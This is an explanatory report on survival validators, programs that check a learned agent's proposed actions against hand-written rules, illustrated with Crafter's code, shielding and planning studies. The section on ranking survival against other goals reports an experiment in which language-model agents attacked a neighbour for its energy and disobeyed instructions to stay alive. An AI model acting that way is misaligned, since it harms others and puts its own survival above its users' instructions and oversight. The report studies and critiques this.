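# Checking a learned agent's actions with hand-written rules about survival

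## What a survival validator is and why agents need one

A survival validator is a program that checks each action an artificial agent is about to take against hand-written rules for keeping the agent alive or in working order, and blocks any action that breaks them. It is separate from the part of the agent that chooses actions. Survival can mean keeping a game character healthy or getting a robot back to its charger before its battery runs out.

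Crafter is a small survival game that researchers built for experiments on learning agents. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) explains that the character loses health once it has run out of food, water or energy. The game ends when no health is left. Suppose the character has one unit of water left and is standing next to iron ore, and the only lake it has seen is a long walk to the west. The agent chooses to keep mining because iron makes better tools, which have helped it before. Before the command reaches the game, a second program checks the water level and the distance to the lake. According to its rules, the character can still reach the lake if it leaves now, but will run out of water on the way if it keeps mining first. The program blocks the command, and the agent has to choose another action.

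### Terms and the basic loop

The policy is whatever chooses the agent's next action. In some agents it is a neural network that has learned from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and in others it is a language model working from a prompt. The state is the agent's whole situation at one moment, including where it is, what it carries and what is near it. A proposed action is one that the policy has chosen but the agent has not yet carried out, such as the mining in the case above.

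A survival validator is a separate program that uses explicit rules to accept or reject an agent's proposed actions. The rules cover survival variables, survival dependencies, and the preconditions and effects of actions. Survival variables are quantities, such as water and health, that must stay within limits for the agent to keep operating. A survival dependency is a cause-and-effect link that such a variable relies on; for instance, health falls when the character has no water. A precondition must be true before an action can work (the character needs a stone pickaxe to collect iron), and an effect is a change that the action makes (the character now has iron, and time has passed).

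The loop then runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the state, or as much of it as it can see.
2. The policy proposes an action.
3. The validator checks the proposal against its rules, using whatever facts it has about the state.
4. If the proposal passes, the agent executes it and the state changes. If it fails, the policy has to propose something else, or the agent carries out a fallback action that the builder chose in advance.

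*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) applies this loop to Minecraft. A language model reads a description of the scene and picks a high-level action, such as mining stone. A checker compares the action with rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, next or eventually. It passes valid actions to a low-level controller and returns invalid ones to the model with the name of the broken rule. Experts wrote some of the rules, for safety. A second language model derives the others from past runs. These are meant to save time, for example by banning the crafting of a second wooden pickaxe. Only the expert-written rules are survival rules as this report uses the term.

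Notation from classical planning helps distinguish the two tests in Step 3. Let γ(s, a) be the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, undefined if a precondition of *a* fails in *s*. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, those from which at least one sequence of actions keeps every survival variable within limits. An ideal validator accepts *a* in *s* if and only if γ(s, a) is defined and belongs to *R*. Mining iron without a pickaxe fails the first test. Mining iron with a pickaxe passes the first test but fails the second if the delay puts the lake out of reach. Just after that fatal choice, the agent is still alive and still has water, so a validator that checked only whether the agent would be alive in the next state would accept every action but the last. Hand-written rules can only approximate *R*, and much of the work of building a validator is improving that approximation.

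### What the word "causal" claims

"Causal validator" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. "Causal" here means only that the validator's rules describe what an action will do, not just what has tended to accompany death.

Rules drawn from old game records can mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose that in the logs of a thousand games, the characters with the most iron died sooner than the others. This pattern may predict death fairly well, but throwing the iron away would not prevent deaths, because long spells underground led to both the iron and the thirst. A program that blocked actions based on how much iron a character carried would block some harmless actions and let a character carrying nothing wander the desert. By contrast, the rule that health falls without water holds whatever the agent's policy, because it is part of the game's code. A validator needs rules of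 this kind because it is meant to change what the agent does, and a pattern drawn from the agent's old behaviour may no longer hold after that change.

A person wrote the causal link into the rule and may have been mistaken. The program does not discover causes or prove that the rule is right. A rule can also cover harm that is likely rather than certain, such as injury from a nearby zombie.

### Names and ancestry

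The literature on survival validators uses other names. In reinforcement learning the usual name is "shield". *SAGE* (2026) describes an action "gate" for household tasks in a simulator, made up of about 250 lines of hand-written rules that never call a language model. "Guard" appears in the name *LogicGuard*, and work on planning with language models uses "verifier" and "critic". These names also cover things that are not hand-written rules. Many shields are generated by an algorithm, and some critics are themselves language models.

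The rules take the same form as the actions in *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which described a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Each action has a name, preconditions and effects. The effects are divided into an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that may no longer be true. When the robot moves from *a* to *y*, the program deletes "the robot is at *a*" and adds "the robot is at *y*". Statements on neither list stay unchanged, so the program does not have to prove after every move that, for example, the furniture is still in the same place.

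That convention makes it easy to get survival rules wrong. Thirst grows whether the character mines, walks or stands still, but a description of mining that lists only the iron gained leaves the water level unchanged. The rule writer has to include the drop in water in every action, or in a separate rule about the passing of time.

The idea of looking ahead comes from shielding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a formal safety requirement, such as never letting the level of a water tank fall below one litre, and a coarse model of how the environment behaves. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. To win, the agent must also avoid every state from which the environment could later force a loss. In the paper's example, a car heading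 for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The resulting shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses or correct an unsafe choice afterward. In both cases, it should forbid only actions that could endanger safety, which the paper calls minimum interference.

A survival validator sits in the second position, but a person writes its rules, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues derive theirs from a model. It therefore lacks their proof that no unsafe state can occur. That proof holds only if the model covers everything the real environment can do, and somebody has to build that model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report that shielding has seen limited use in practice, which they attribute to missing software and the expertise needed to build models. Hand-written rules are easier to adopt but give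 less assurance of safety.

The most recent precursor, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024), proposes that a language model guess a plan and outside critics test it. Hard critics check correctness, including causal correctness and resource limits, while soft critics judge style. Their objections, which can range from a bare rejection to a full list of faults, become the language model's next prompt. Any guarantee comes from the hard critics alone, and holds only to the extent that their model of the world is accurate. A survival validator is in effect a hard critic that checks one action at a time.

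### How often agents propose actions that cannot work

The most direct evidence for such a device comes from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026), which gave language models 50 planning tasks in plain English, ten of them with no solution. Each task had a hidden, exact model in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, that could check automatically whether an action was possible and whether the goal had been reached. Three of the five subject areas were standard in planning research: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and moving parcels by truck and aeroplane. The other two, server traffic and hospital beds, were new.

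The four models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each was tested offline, writing a whole plan under one of six prompting strategies, and online, acting step by step under one of three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 runs. Online, an agent could query the state at any time, but a single action whose preconditions did not hold ended the run. The paper's conclusion describes the plans as short, from 2 to 30 actions. This is true for 35 of the 40 solvable tasks, but the shortest solutions to the other five, all about parcels, take 39 to 63 actions.

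Inapplicable actions were the main cause of failure. Offline, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained at least one, depending on the prompting strategy. Online, such an action ended 66% to 68% of the runs on solvable tasks. The best combination offline solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks and the best online combination solved 40%, although an online agent could always have planned first and then carried out the plan. Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh query of the state.

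One of the three agent designs had a built-in reviewer, a second call to the same language model that could reject an action. Inapplicable actions still ended 66% of its runs, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and many more runs used up their budget of calls. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the model should not decide whether anything gets checked, and they advise designers to block inapplicable actions with validators. They leave open whether an agent would recover after a rejection.

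This evidence only partly applies to survival. It covers the first of the two tests, whether an action can work at all, and the tasks involve no survival needs such as thirst. The study also treated every inapplicable action as fatal because such an action might be unsafe or illegal in a deployed system, whereas in Crafter, trying to mine iron without the right pickaxe only wastes a turn.

### How the tested models compare with stronger ones

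The four models are also old. The two from OpenAI date from the summer of 2024, and the study deliberately left out models that reason at length before they answer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 much harder planning tasks. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved 20 of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Stronger models have come out since, so the claim in the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper, that language models can't plan, is out of date. The failure rates in the October study should not be taken to describe the best systems.

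Progress has been less even than those totals suggest. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% without help on PlanBench, an easier set of planning problems, while GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a formal planning system. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ASIWorld* that most of the frontier systems they tested in a survival game sustained themselves reliably, though they differed widely in combat.

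The evidence from tool use is more mixed. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of 200 tasks in which an agent calls software tools in sequence. When the agent followed an unchecked plan, every call was executable in only 47% of runs on one set and 48% on the other. A check before execution raised both figures to 94%. Two things limit how far this result applies to survival rules. First, following an unchecked plan caused some of the failures, since agents without a binding plan made fewer impossible calls. Second, the checker was another language model, which seems at odds with the October study, where the reviewer was useless. The most likely explanation is that the checker had better information. Rezaeian and colleagues gave it the tool descriptions and a summary of the state, whereas the reviewer had only a history in which the agent had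 hardly ever looked at the state.

The case for a validator now depends on which policies people run and how errors accumulate over long runs, and no longer on language models being bad at planning. Many of these policies are small trained networks or cheap models, because a frontier model is slow and expensive to consult at every step. If a policy makes a fatal choice once in a thousand decisions and the errors are independent, its chance of surviving a thousand decisions is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A character that dies can't make up for the mistake at a later step, whereas a failed tool call can often be repeated, and in the tests of Rezaeian and colleagues GPT-5.4 with its unchecked plan still reached the right final result in 94% of runs on one of the two sets.

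## Choosing what to protect and writing down what it depends on

Before writing any rules, a builder has to decide whose survival the rules will protect. A rule that protects a delivery robot by keeping its battery charged might make it abandon an urgent errand for its owner or push past a pedestrian on the way to its charger.

Survival competes with other goals even in Crafter, where nobody else can get hurt. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) describes a reward of one point the first time an agent reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and a penalty of 0.1 points for every health point lost. Death carries no further penalty, and health never exceeds nine points, so an agent that dies loses at most 0.9 points, less than it gains from one new achievement. An agent near the end of its 10,000 steps would score more by dying for a diamond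 than by staying safe without one. A validator that blocked the attempt would protect the character but work against the goal Hafner set.

### Ranking the agent's survival against other goals

Some language models already put their own survival ahead of instructions. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Moving used two units of energy, standing still used one, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt did not tell the agents to survive, but it explained what would kill them and what they could gain from an attack.

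In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

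In another test, the prompt included an instruction to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. Seven of the eight models always complied when the route was safe. When the prompt included a warning that the route crossed poison that would soon kill the agent, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

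This is weak evidence for an instinct. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. One sentence in the prompt also changed GPT-4o's behaviour drastically. Masumori and Ikegami associate high attack rates with the strongest models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Refusing to cross the poison may also have been sensible. The models that always complied got fewer than seven cells north on average, compared with about 14 for most models on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure.

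The experiments are more useful as a warning to rule writers. GPT-4o sometimes put survival before the instruction, whereas a hard rule would do so every time. A validator that rejects any action leading to the agent's death would have stopped all eight models at the poison, whatever the user wanted. If the agent's own energy were the only survival variable in the rules, the validator would accept killing the neighbour in the experiment without food, because that raises the agent's energy, and might reject sharing, because that lowers it. The rules protect the neighbour only if the builder includes its survival in them.

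The builder therefore needs to rank the rules. For a machine that works among people, a sensible order puts their safety first, then any authorised command to stop or shut down, then the machine's own survival. A rule that protects battery charge should never make the machine avoid being switched off. Ordinary instructions are harder to rank. The owner of a cheap drone may be willing to lose it in the search for a missing hiker, so the rule against flying too far to return needs an override, and the rule file should state who can use it.

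### What the Crafter character needs

The character is the only thing to protect, so the next step is to list what its survival depends on. The figures below come from two files, `data.yaml` and `objects.py`, in the game's source code, which Hafner (2021) also published. Health, food, water (called "drink" in the code) and energy all start at their maximum of nine. One step is one action.

| Quantity | What lowers it | What raises it |
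|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 point every 26 steps awake, or every 51 asleep | Eating a cow (6 points) or a ripe plant (4 points) |
| Water | 1 point every 21 steps awake, or every 41 asleep | Drinking at a lake (1 point per action) |
| Energy | 1 point every 31 steps awake | Sleeping (1 point every 11 steps) |
| Health, through unmet needs | 1 point every 16 steps awake, or every 31 asleep, while food, water or energy is at zero | 1 point every 26 steps awake, or every 13 asleep, while all three are above zero |
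| Health, through injury | Zombie: 2 points, or 7 if the character is asleep. Arrow: 2 points. Lava: all of it | Recovers at the same rate as above |

Zero energy does not harm the character while it is asleep. Food and water allow health to recover but do not restore it directly, and one unit of food is as effective as nine.

The odd-looking intervals come from hidden counters. The thirst counter rises by one on each waking step. When it passes 20, the code resets it and removes a unit of water, so each unit lasts 21 waking steps. A full supply of water therefore lasts 189 waking steps, food 234 and energy 279. Health has its own counter, which rises while all three needs are met and falls otherwise. The character gains a health point when this counter passes 25 and loses one when it falls below −15.

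Under these rules, a character that stood still from the start and was never attacked would run out of water at step 189, lose its first health point at step 210, and die at step 338.

The character can live for about 150 steps after its water runs out, so the builder has to choose whether to protect water or health. A rule that keeps water above zero, the limit used in the mining case at the start, will block many trips that the character would survive. A rule that only keeps health above zero allows those trips, but the character may reach the lake too weak to survive a zombie. One compromise is to let water run out but keep a reserve of five health points, enough to survive two blows from a zombie while awake.

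A zombie can move next to the character and strike within the same step, so a rule that reacts only to a zombie in the next cell reacts too late. The zombie can then strike again every six steps. The character needs five hits to kill it without a sword, but only one with an iron sword.

Sleep is the riskiest ordinary action because once the character is asleep, the game ignores the policy's commands until energy is full or something hurts the character. Sleeping from zero energy to full takes about 100 steps and uses two or three units of water. A zombie attack on a sleeping character removes seven health points, which is fatal unless the character has at least eight. A validator therefore has to check for these dangers before the character falls asleep.

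### Where the code and its descriptions mislead

Lava is the most dangerous material for a rule writer to misread. In `objects.py`, Hafner adds lava to the materials the player can walk on and sets health to zero when the player moves onto it. The "walkable" list in the settings file, `data.yaml`, is the general one for creatures and includes only grass, path and sand. Someone who read only that file would expect lava to block the player like a wall, so that moving into it would only waste a turn. A validator built on that assumption would let a player at full health walk to its death. The settings file also includes a remedy, which is to cover the lava by placing a stone on it.

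Hunger and thirst together drain health no faster than either alone, because all unmet needs share a single health counter. A rule that added the two harms together would predict death in half the real time and block harmless detours. The second unmet need still matters because the character keeps losing health until it has dealt with both, so it may have to reach both a lake and a cow.

Hafner's paper also differs from the code in places. It describes health as falling once food, water or rest reaches zero. In the code, a character whose needs have been met until then loses its first health point only 16 to 41 steps later, depending on its health counter. A rule based on the paper would be too strict, so it would block some safe actions but would not endanger the character.

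The paper's account of monsters leads to the opposite error, because a rule that assumed they move randomly would underestimate the danger and accept harmful actions. Hafner writes that creatures "move randomly", but in the code a zombie within eight cells of the player, counting horizontal plus vertical steps, tries to move towards the player nine times out of ten. The agent sees only four cells to either side and three up or down, so a zombie may be approaching before it comes into view.

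Some dependencies are even easier to miss. A planted sapling becomes edible after a little over 300 steps, but only if the character stays nearby, because the game doesn't update anything 18 or more cells away. A character that plants a sapling, explores for 300 steps and comes back hungry may find it no riper. A cow standing next to the sapling is also enough to destroy it, so the character may come back to find it gone.

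The displayed levels also omit some detail. One remaining unit of water may last from one to 21 waking steps, depending on a thirst counter that the game does not show. Drinking resets the counter, so a validator can work out how long the unit will last by counting steps since the last drink. Without that count, it should assume the unit will last only one more step.

### Where else rules can come from

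Most agents act in environments without readable source code, so their builders have to rely on manuals, experts and records of earlier failures. In *Automated Playing of Survival Video Games with Commonsense Reasoning*, Hargreaves, Nguyen and colleagues worked this way with Don't Starve, a commercial game whose character needs food, sanity and, at night, a source of light.

They wrote their rules in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can express a default with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". An addition to the game turns what is on screen into statements such as "this tree can be chopped", and the program then looks for actions whose conditions hold. One rule proposes chopping a tree if the character is holding an axe, has fewer than ten logs and has daylight to work in. Because these rules choose the agent's actions, the program is a policy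 and not a validator, but a validator would check the same kind of conditions.

Hargreaves and colleagues drew on a beginners' guide from a wiki for players and found that it left out much of what they needed. It tells players to keep away from spiders but not how far away, and to collect everything in sight but not how much is enough. A person fills in such details without thinking, but the program needed a number for each, which the researchers had to choose.

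The character was meant to survive for at least seven days. In eight unaided runs it lasted 5.25 days on average and reached the seventh day twice. Frogs killed it three times, a hound once, and a monster once after its sanity ran out. It also starved twice and died once in the dark. The paper's conclusion mentions survival for seven days, but only the two best runs reached it. One would expect deaths from frogs and hounds with a guide that gives no distances, though Hargreaves and colleagues do not trace any death to a particular rule. The starvation deaths are more instructive because the program did have rules about food, and such rules do not ensure that the character starts looking for food in time.

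Their code also shows how a reviewer can misread a rule. A condition named `sufficient_amount` is true when the character has too little of something. The program works as intended, but someone checking the rules by name would think the condition meant the character had enough. A condition's name should describe exactly when the condition is true.

Each source of rules has typical faults. Source code gives exact numbers, but only for one version of a simulated world, and it includes behavior the programmer didn't intend. In Crafter, a zombie that has just lost its last health point can still strike once before it disappears. Manuals describe what the designers intended and tend to leave out amounts and delays. Experts know the amounts but may never have put them into words, so it helps to ask them about particular cases, such as how close a spider can come before they run.

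Records of deaths are good for finding rules that nobody thought of, but they usually name only the final blow. If a character goes without water until it has two health points left and a zombie then kills it, the log will list only the zombie as the cause. Such records also need to be compared with games in which the character lived. If 60% of deaths happen at night, night is dangerous only if the character spends much less than 60% of its time in the dark.

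### Testing a link by changing one variable

A builder who finds a likely causal link in a manual or a log can test it by changing only the supposed cause. Crafter makes this easy because one starting number, the seed, determines all its randomness. Two games with the same seed and the same actions stay identical until the builder changes something in one of them.

To test the link from water to health, the builder could start two such games, one with water set to zero and the other with water left at nine, and have both characters stand still for 48 steps. Going by the code, the first character should lose three health points to thirst and the second none. Any zombie would attack both alike. In a third copy, with food and water both at zero, the character should again lose three points. A builder who expected the two harms to add up would have predicted six and could now correct the rule.

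Setting a low water level directly is important because the builder can then test a character that hasn't spent a long time underground, where skeletons may also have hurt it.

A single trial can still mislead a builder into thinking, for example, that lava is survivable. Moving onto lava sets health to zero, but if the health counter completes its cycle on the same step, the code adds a point back before it checks for death, and the character survives with one health point. For a character that is awake and has all its needs met, this can happen on about one step in 26.

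*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such testing is when the environment is designed to mislead. In it, 30 language models had to design drones that survive dangerous missions. Each model decides how much armour to put on each part, tries out designs on up to 200 drones, and submits a final design for a test on 1,000. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms often destroy the antenna, which makes the drone harder to find, so many of the survivors come back with damaged antennas. The best design leaves the antenna with no armour and gives a survival rate of about 82%, even though the damage makes adding armour there seem the obvious response.

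The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% across all 14 scenarios. Chen and colleagues also report 49.0% to 52.7% for baselines they describe as rule-based. These baselines only submit the original design, choose armour at random or give every part the maximum, and they use no knowledge of what destroys a drone. Their scores show how far a designer gets without that knowledge, so they don't measure how well hand-written survival rules based on it would do.

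Two runs from the antenna scenarios show the difference between a useful test and a wasted one. In the first, the model gpt-oss-120b doubled the antenna's armour from its default of 10, and six of ten drones survived. It then removed the armour, and 17 of 20 survived. The difference could have been luck with so few drones, but the model also found a mechanism that explained it, and its final design achieved 82.5%.

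MiMo-V2-Flash began just as well in the other run, changing only one variable. It raised the antenna's armour from 5 to 15, and only nine of 20 drones survived. This was a useful warning, but the model kept the extra armour, strengthened the camera and the gun too, and never tested a lower value for the antenna. Survival fell to 12 in 30, and the results no longer showed which part was responsible. Its final design achieved 53.2%.

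### When an action is valid but its effect is unknown

Sometimes a builder has records but can't run an experiment. Rovai (2026) argues in *CIVeX* that the usual checks on an agent's actions are then not enough, because an action can be well formed, permitted and possible even when nobody knows whether it will help or harm.

Suppose the records of many Crafter games show that characters with swords lose more health than those without. A character can make a sword if it has wood and stands near a table, but checking these conditions doesn't tell us how swords affect health. As with the iron and the early deaths, the pattern may come from a common cause, or confounder. For example, characters in open grassland may meet more zombies and also make swords sooner.

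In the notation of causal inference, let *T* be 1 if the character has a sword and 0 if not, and let *Y* be the health it loses. The records give E[*Y* | *T* = 1], the average loss among characters that happened to have swords. The builder needs E[*Y* | do(*T* = 1)], the average loss if every character received one. If terrain, *Z*, is the only common cause and the records include it, the second quantity follows from the first kind of data:

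E[*Y* | do(*T* = 1)] = Σ E[*Y* | *T* = 1, *Z* = *z*] P(*Z* = *z*), summed over every type of terrain *z*.

The builder finds the average loss with a sword in each terrain and weights each average by how common that terrain is. The builder then does the same for characters without swords and compares the two results to find the sword's effect. An effect is identifiable if it can be calculated from the available data and an agreed diagram of causes. If the records omit terrain, this calculation is impossible, however many games they cover.

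Before an agent acts, Rovai's program checks the action using a causal diagram that somebody has supplied, and returns one of four verdicts. It executes the action if the effect is identifiable and a cautious estimate shows a benefit, and rejects it if the estimate falls short or the cost is too high. If the effect is not identifiable, the program calls for an experiment if the action is reversible and its cost is low, and otherwise abstains.

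Rovai tested CIVeX on 840 simulated cases, such as database changes, in which a hidden common cause made harmful actions look good and good ones look harmful. A gate that allowed everything not on a forbidden list carried out every harmful action, which made up 45.5% of the cases. CIVeX carried out none of the harmful actions and about 72% of the safe ones. This result depended on experiments, which the simulation supplied as perfect randomised trials, and CIVeX carried out no actions without them.

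The guarantee also depends on the diagram being correct. If it is, and the statistical assumptions hold, the chance of carrying out a harmful action is at most 5% at the setting Rovai used. Rovai tested some wrong diagrams, but only ones that treated known common causes as hidden, which makes the program more cautious. The dangerous mistake is to leave out a common cause altogether, and a person writing survival rules could easily do so.

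The problem hardly arises for rules taken from Crafter's code, but it does for rules based on logs and for any real robot. A builder can test many of those links safely, for example by fitting a half-charged battery and measuring how far the robot gets. Other tests, such as driving an expensive robot down a staircase, could wreck it. The builder can then use a simulation or a cheap copy instead, or keep the rule untested and accept some false blocks. The rule file should record which option the builder chose, so that a reviewer can see which rules rest on a guess.

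## Turning dependencies into checks on a proposed action

The builder has to turn the link "no water, so health falls" into a check before using it to decide whether a thirsty character may mine one more piece of iron. A check is a piece of code that takes the current state and a proposed action and returns accept or reject. Four kinds of check cover most survival rules: precondition checks, threshold rules, threat-proximity rules and reachability checks. Each kind is harder to write than the one before because it needs more facts about the world.

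### Precondition checks

A precondition check accepts an action only if everything the action needs is already true:

accept *a* in *s* only if *p*(*s*) is true for every precondition *p* of *a*

```
def can_work(state, action):
    return all(p(state) for p in PRECONDITIONS[action])
```

In Crafter, making an iron pickaxe takes one wood, one coal and one iron, and both a table and a furnace must be within one cell of the character, diagonals included. If anything is missing, the command does nothing, but the step still passes. *From Laws to Motivation* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) models this by replacing the failed action with the game's "do nothing" command. A validator should do the same when it predicts survival effects, because thirst also grows during a failed command.

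Chen, Xiao and colleagues had a language model infer the preconditions from records of human play, using ten successful and ten failed attempts at each of Crafter's 22 achievements. They warn that the resulting list can be too strict. For example, it may require two pieces of wood for a pickaxe that takes one, and a validator using that rule would block valid actions. Their entry for fighting a zombie also mixes a precondition (the character must face the zombie) with advice (weapons help), and a validator should enforce only the precondition.

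### Threshold rules

A threshold rule watches one survival variable *x* and a fixed limit θ:

reject *a* in *s* if *x*(*s*) ≤ θ, unless *a* helps to restore *x*

```
def above_limit(state, action):
    return state.water > LIMIT or action in LEADS_TO_WATER
```

The rule is easy to write and review, but it doesn't account for where the character is. Suppose the rule fires when the character has three units of water left, which is 63 waking steps before the water runs out. If a lake is five steps away, the rule interrupts useful work almost 60 steps too early. If the nearest lake is 80 steps away, the rule fires 17 steps too late.

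Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem. Crafter's map is 64 cells square, so opposite corners are 126 steps apart even with nothing in the way. To cover that trip, the limit would have to be six units out of nine. After a full drink, the character would have only 63 steps for everything else before it had to go back for water, even if it had stayed on the shore.

Thresholds work better when distance hardly varies. A cleaning robot that never leaves one room is always within a known distance of its charger, so a fixed battery limit may be enough.

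### Threat-proximity rules

A rule about enemies has to combine distance, speed and damage. Let *d* be the distance to the enemy after the agent's own move, *r* the enemy's reach, *v* its speed in cells per step, *c* the number of steps between its blows, *D* the damage per blow, *h* the agent's health and *n* the number of steps the action takes. The enemy's first blow can come at step

*t* = max(1, (*d* − *r*)/*v*), rounded up,

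and the number of blows it can land during the action is

*N* = 0 if *n* < *t*, and otherwise 1 + (*n* − *t*)/*c*, rounded down.

The rule accepts the action only if the agent's remaining health, *h* − *N* × *D*, would be above zero or, if the builder has chosen a reserve, at least that reserve.

```
def survives_threat(state, action, enemy):
    d = distance(predict(state, action).position, enemy.position)
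    t = max(1, ceil((d - enemy.reach) / enemy.speed))
    n = duration(action)
    blows = 0 if n < t else 1 + (n - t) // enemy.interval
    return state.health - blows * enemy.damage > 0
```

A Crafter zombie moves one cell per step, has a reach of one cell, and can strike every six steps. If a zombie is four cells away and the character plans to wait beside a plant for ten steps, the first blow can land at step 3 and the second at step 9. Together they would remove four health points, so the rule allows the wait if the character has five health points but rejects it if the character has four.

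The calculation assumes that the zombie always moves toward the player, although it sometimes wanders off, and ignores any wall between them. It also covers only enemies that the validator knows about. In Hafner's code, new zombies appear at least six cells from the player, so one that appears after the check needs several steps to arrive. A ten-step wait gives it enough time, so the validator should repeat the check at every step.

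### Reachability checks

A reachability check compares the time a trip needs with the time the agent has. Let *n*(*a*) be the number of steps the proposed action takes, *L* the number of steps from where it leaves the agent to the resource (including the step that uses it), *T* the number of steps until the survival variable runs out, and *m* a safety margin. Then:

accept *a* only if *n*(*a*) + *L* + *m* ≤ *T*

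```
def can_still_reach_water(state, action, margin):
    after = predict(state, action)
    moves = shortest_path(after.position, "water", state.known_map)
    if moves is None:
        return False
    return duration(action) + moves + 1 + margin <= steps_of_water(state)
```

The mining case at the start uses this rule. Suppose the character has 20 steps of water left, the lake is 17 moves away, drinking takes one more step, and the margin is two steps. Mining first needs 1 + 18 + 2 = 21 steps, which is more than 20, so the validator blocks it. Walking one cell towards the lake needs 1 + 17 + 2 = 20 steps, so it passes.

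The margin must cover anything the formula leaves out, such as a cow standing in a narrow passage or a detour around a zombie. The distance should come from a path search over the cells the agent has seen, with unseen cells treated as blocked. A straight-line distance is never longer than the real walk, so in a reachability check it can make the lake seem closer than it is and cause missed dangers. In a threat rule, it can make the zombie seem too close and cause false blocks.

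Separate checks for each need can all pass even when the agent can no longer survive. Suppose a lake lies 40 steps to the west and the only cow 40 steps to the east, and both water and food will run out in 50 steps. The agent can reach either one in time, but after drinking it is 80 steps from the cow with ten steps of food left. The check has to cover the whole route, so the builder needs a more general idea of when an agent can still survive.

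### Recoverable states

In viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits, the introduction's set of recoverable states, *R*, is called the viability kernel. In a game with chance events, a fixed sequence of actions is not enough to keep the agent safe, so the agent needs a policy that reacts to what happens. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines the kernel in terms of probability. Let *V*^π(*s*) be the chance that an agent following policy π from state *s* ever breaks a limit, and let *V*\*(*s*) be the lowest value that any policy can achieve. The kernel is the set of states where *V*\*(*s*) = 0.

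On a small grid, a program can find the kernel by working backwards from failure. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives the procedure in the form a validator needs, with pairs of states and actions:

```
pairs = all (s, a) where action a in state s does not fail at once
repeat:
    viable = all s that still have at least one pair
    remove every (s, a) whose next state is not in viable
until nothing changes
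```

In a simple example, a corridor has a lake at one end and four cells leading away from it. At each step, the character moves one cell or stays put, and uses one unit of water. Reaching the lake refills its supply to three units. If it runs out anywhere else, it dies. The table shows which states remain after the procedure.

| Water left | At the lake | 1 cell away | 2 cells away | 3 cells away | 4 cells away |
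|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | kept | kept | kept | kept | removed in round 3 |
| 2 | – | kept | kept | removed in round 2 | removed in round 2 |
| 1 | – | kept | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |

Round 1 removes the states in which every action is immediately fatal. Round 2 removes those in which every action leads to a state that round 1 removed, and round 3 repeats this step. Round 4 removes nothing, so the procedure stops with seven of the 13 states left.

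A character four cells from the lake cannot reach it alive, because even a full supply of water lasts only three steps. Two units are enough to reach the lake from two cells away but not from three, so no threshold on water alone can separate the recoverable states from the rest. The validator can also use the combinations of water and distance that allow survival to decide which actions to accept. With two units left and two cells to go, the only acceptable action is a step towards the lake.

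In this corridor, the kernel is the set of states where the distance is no greater than the water left, so a reachability check with no margin matches it exactly. This no longer holds once the world has a second need or an enemy.

### Why large worlds need approximations

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) points out that the procedure always finishes on a finite grid. However, the grid may be far too large for the procedure to be practical. Crafter's map has 4,096 cells, which combine with the displayed levels of health, food, water and energy to give about 37 million states in which the character is alive. Including the hidden counters behind those levels raises the number above 30 trillion, even without counting zombies or trees. Every game also has a new map.

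A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the program has to lay a grid over the possible states, which introduces errors. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes a standard grid method whose result generally includes some points outside the true kernel. The racing paper says that under certain technical assumptions the result stays inside the kernel. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), a grid of finite resolution guarantees neither result and may label unsafe states as safe. A builder should therefore not assume that a computed kernel contains only safe states.

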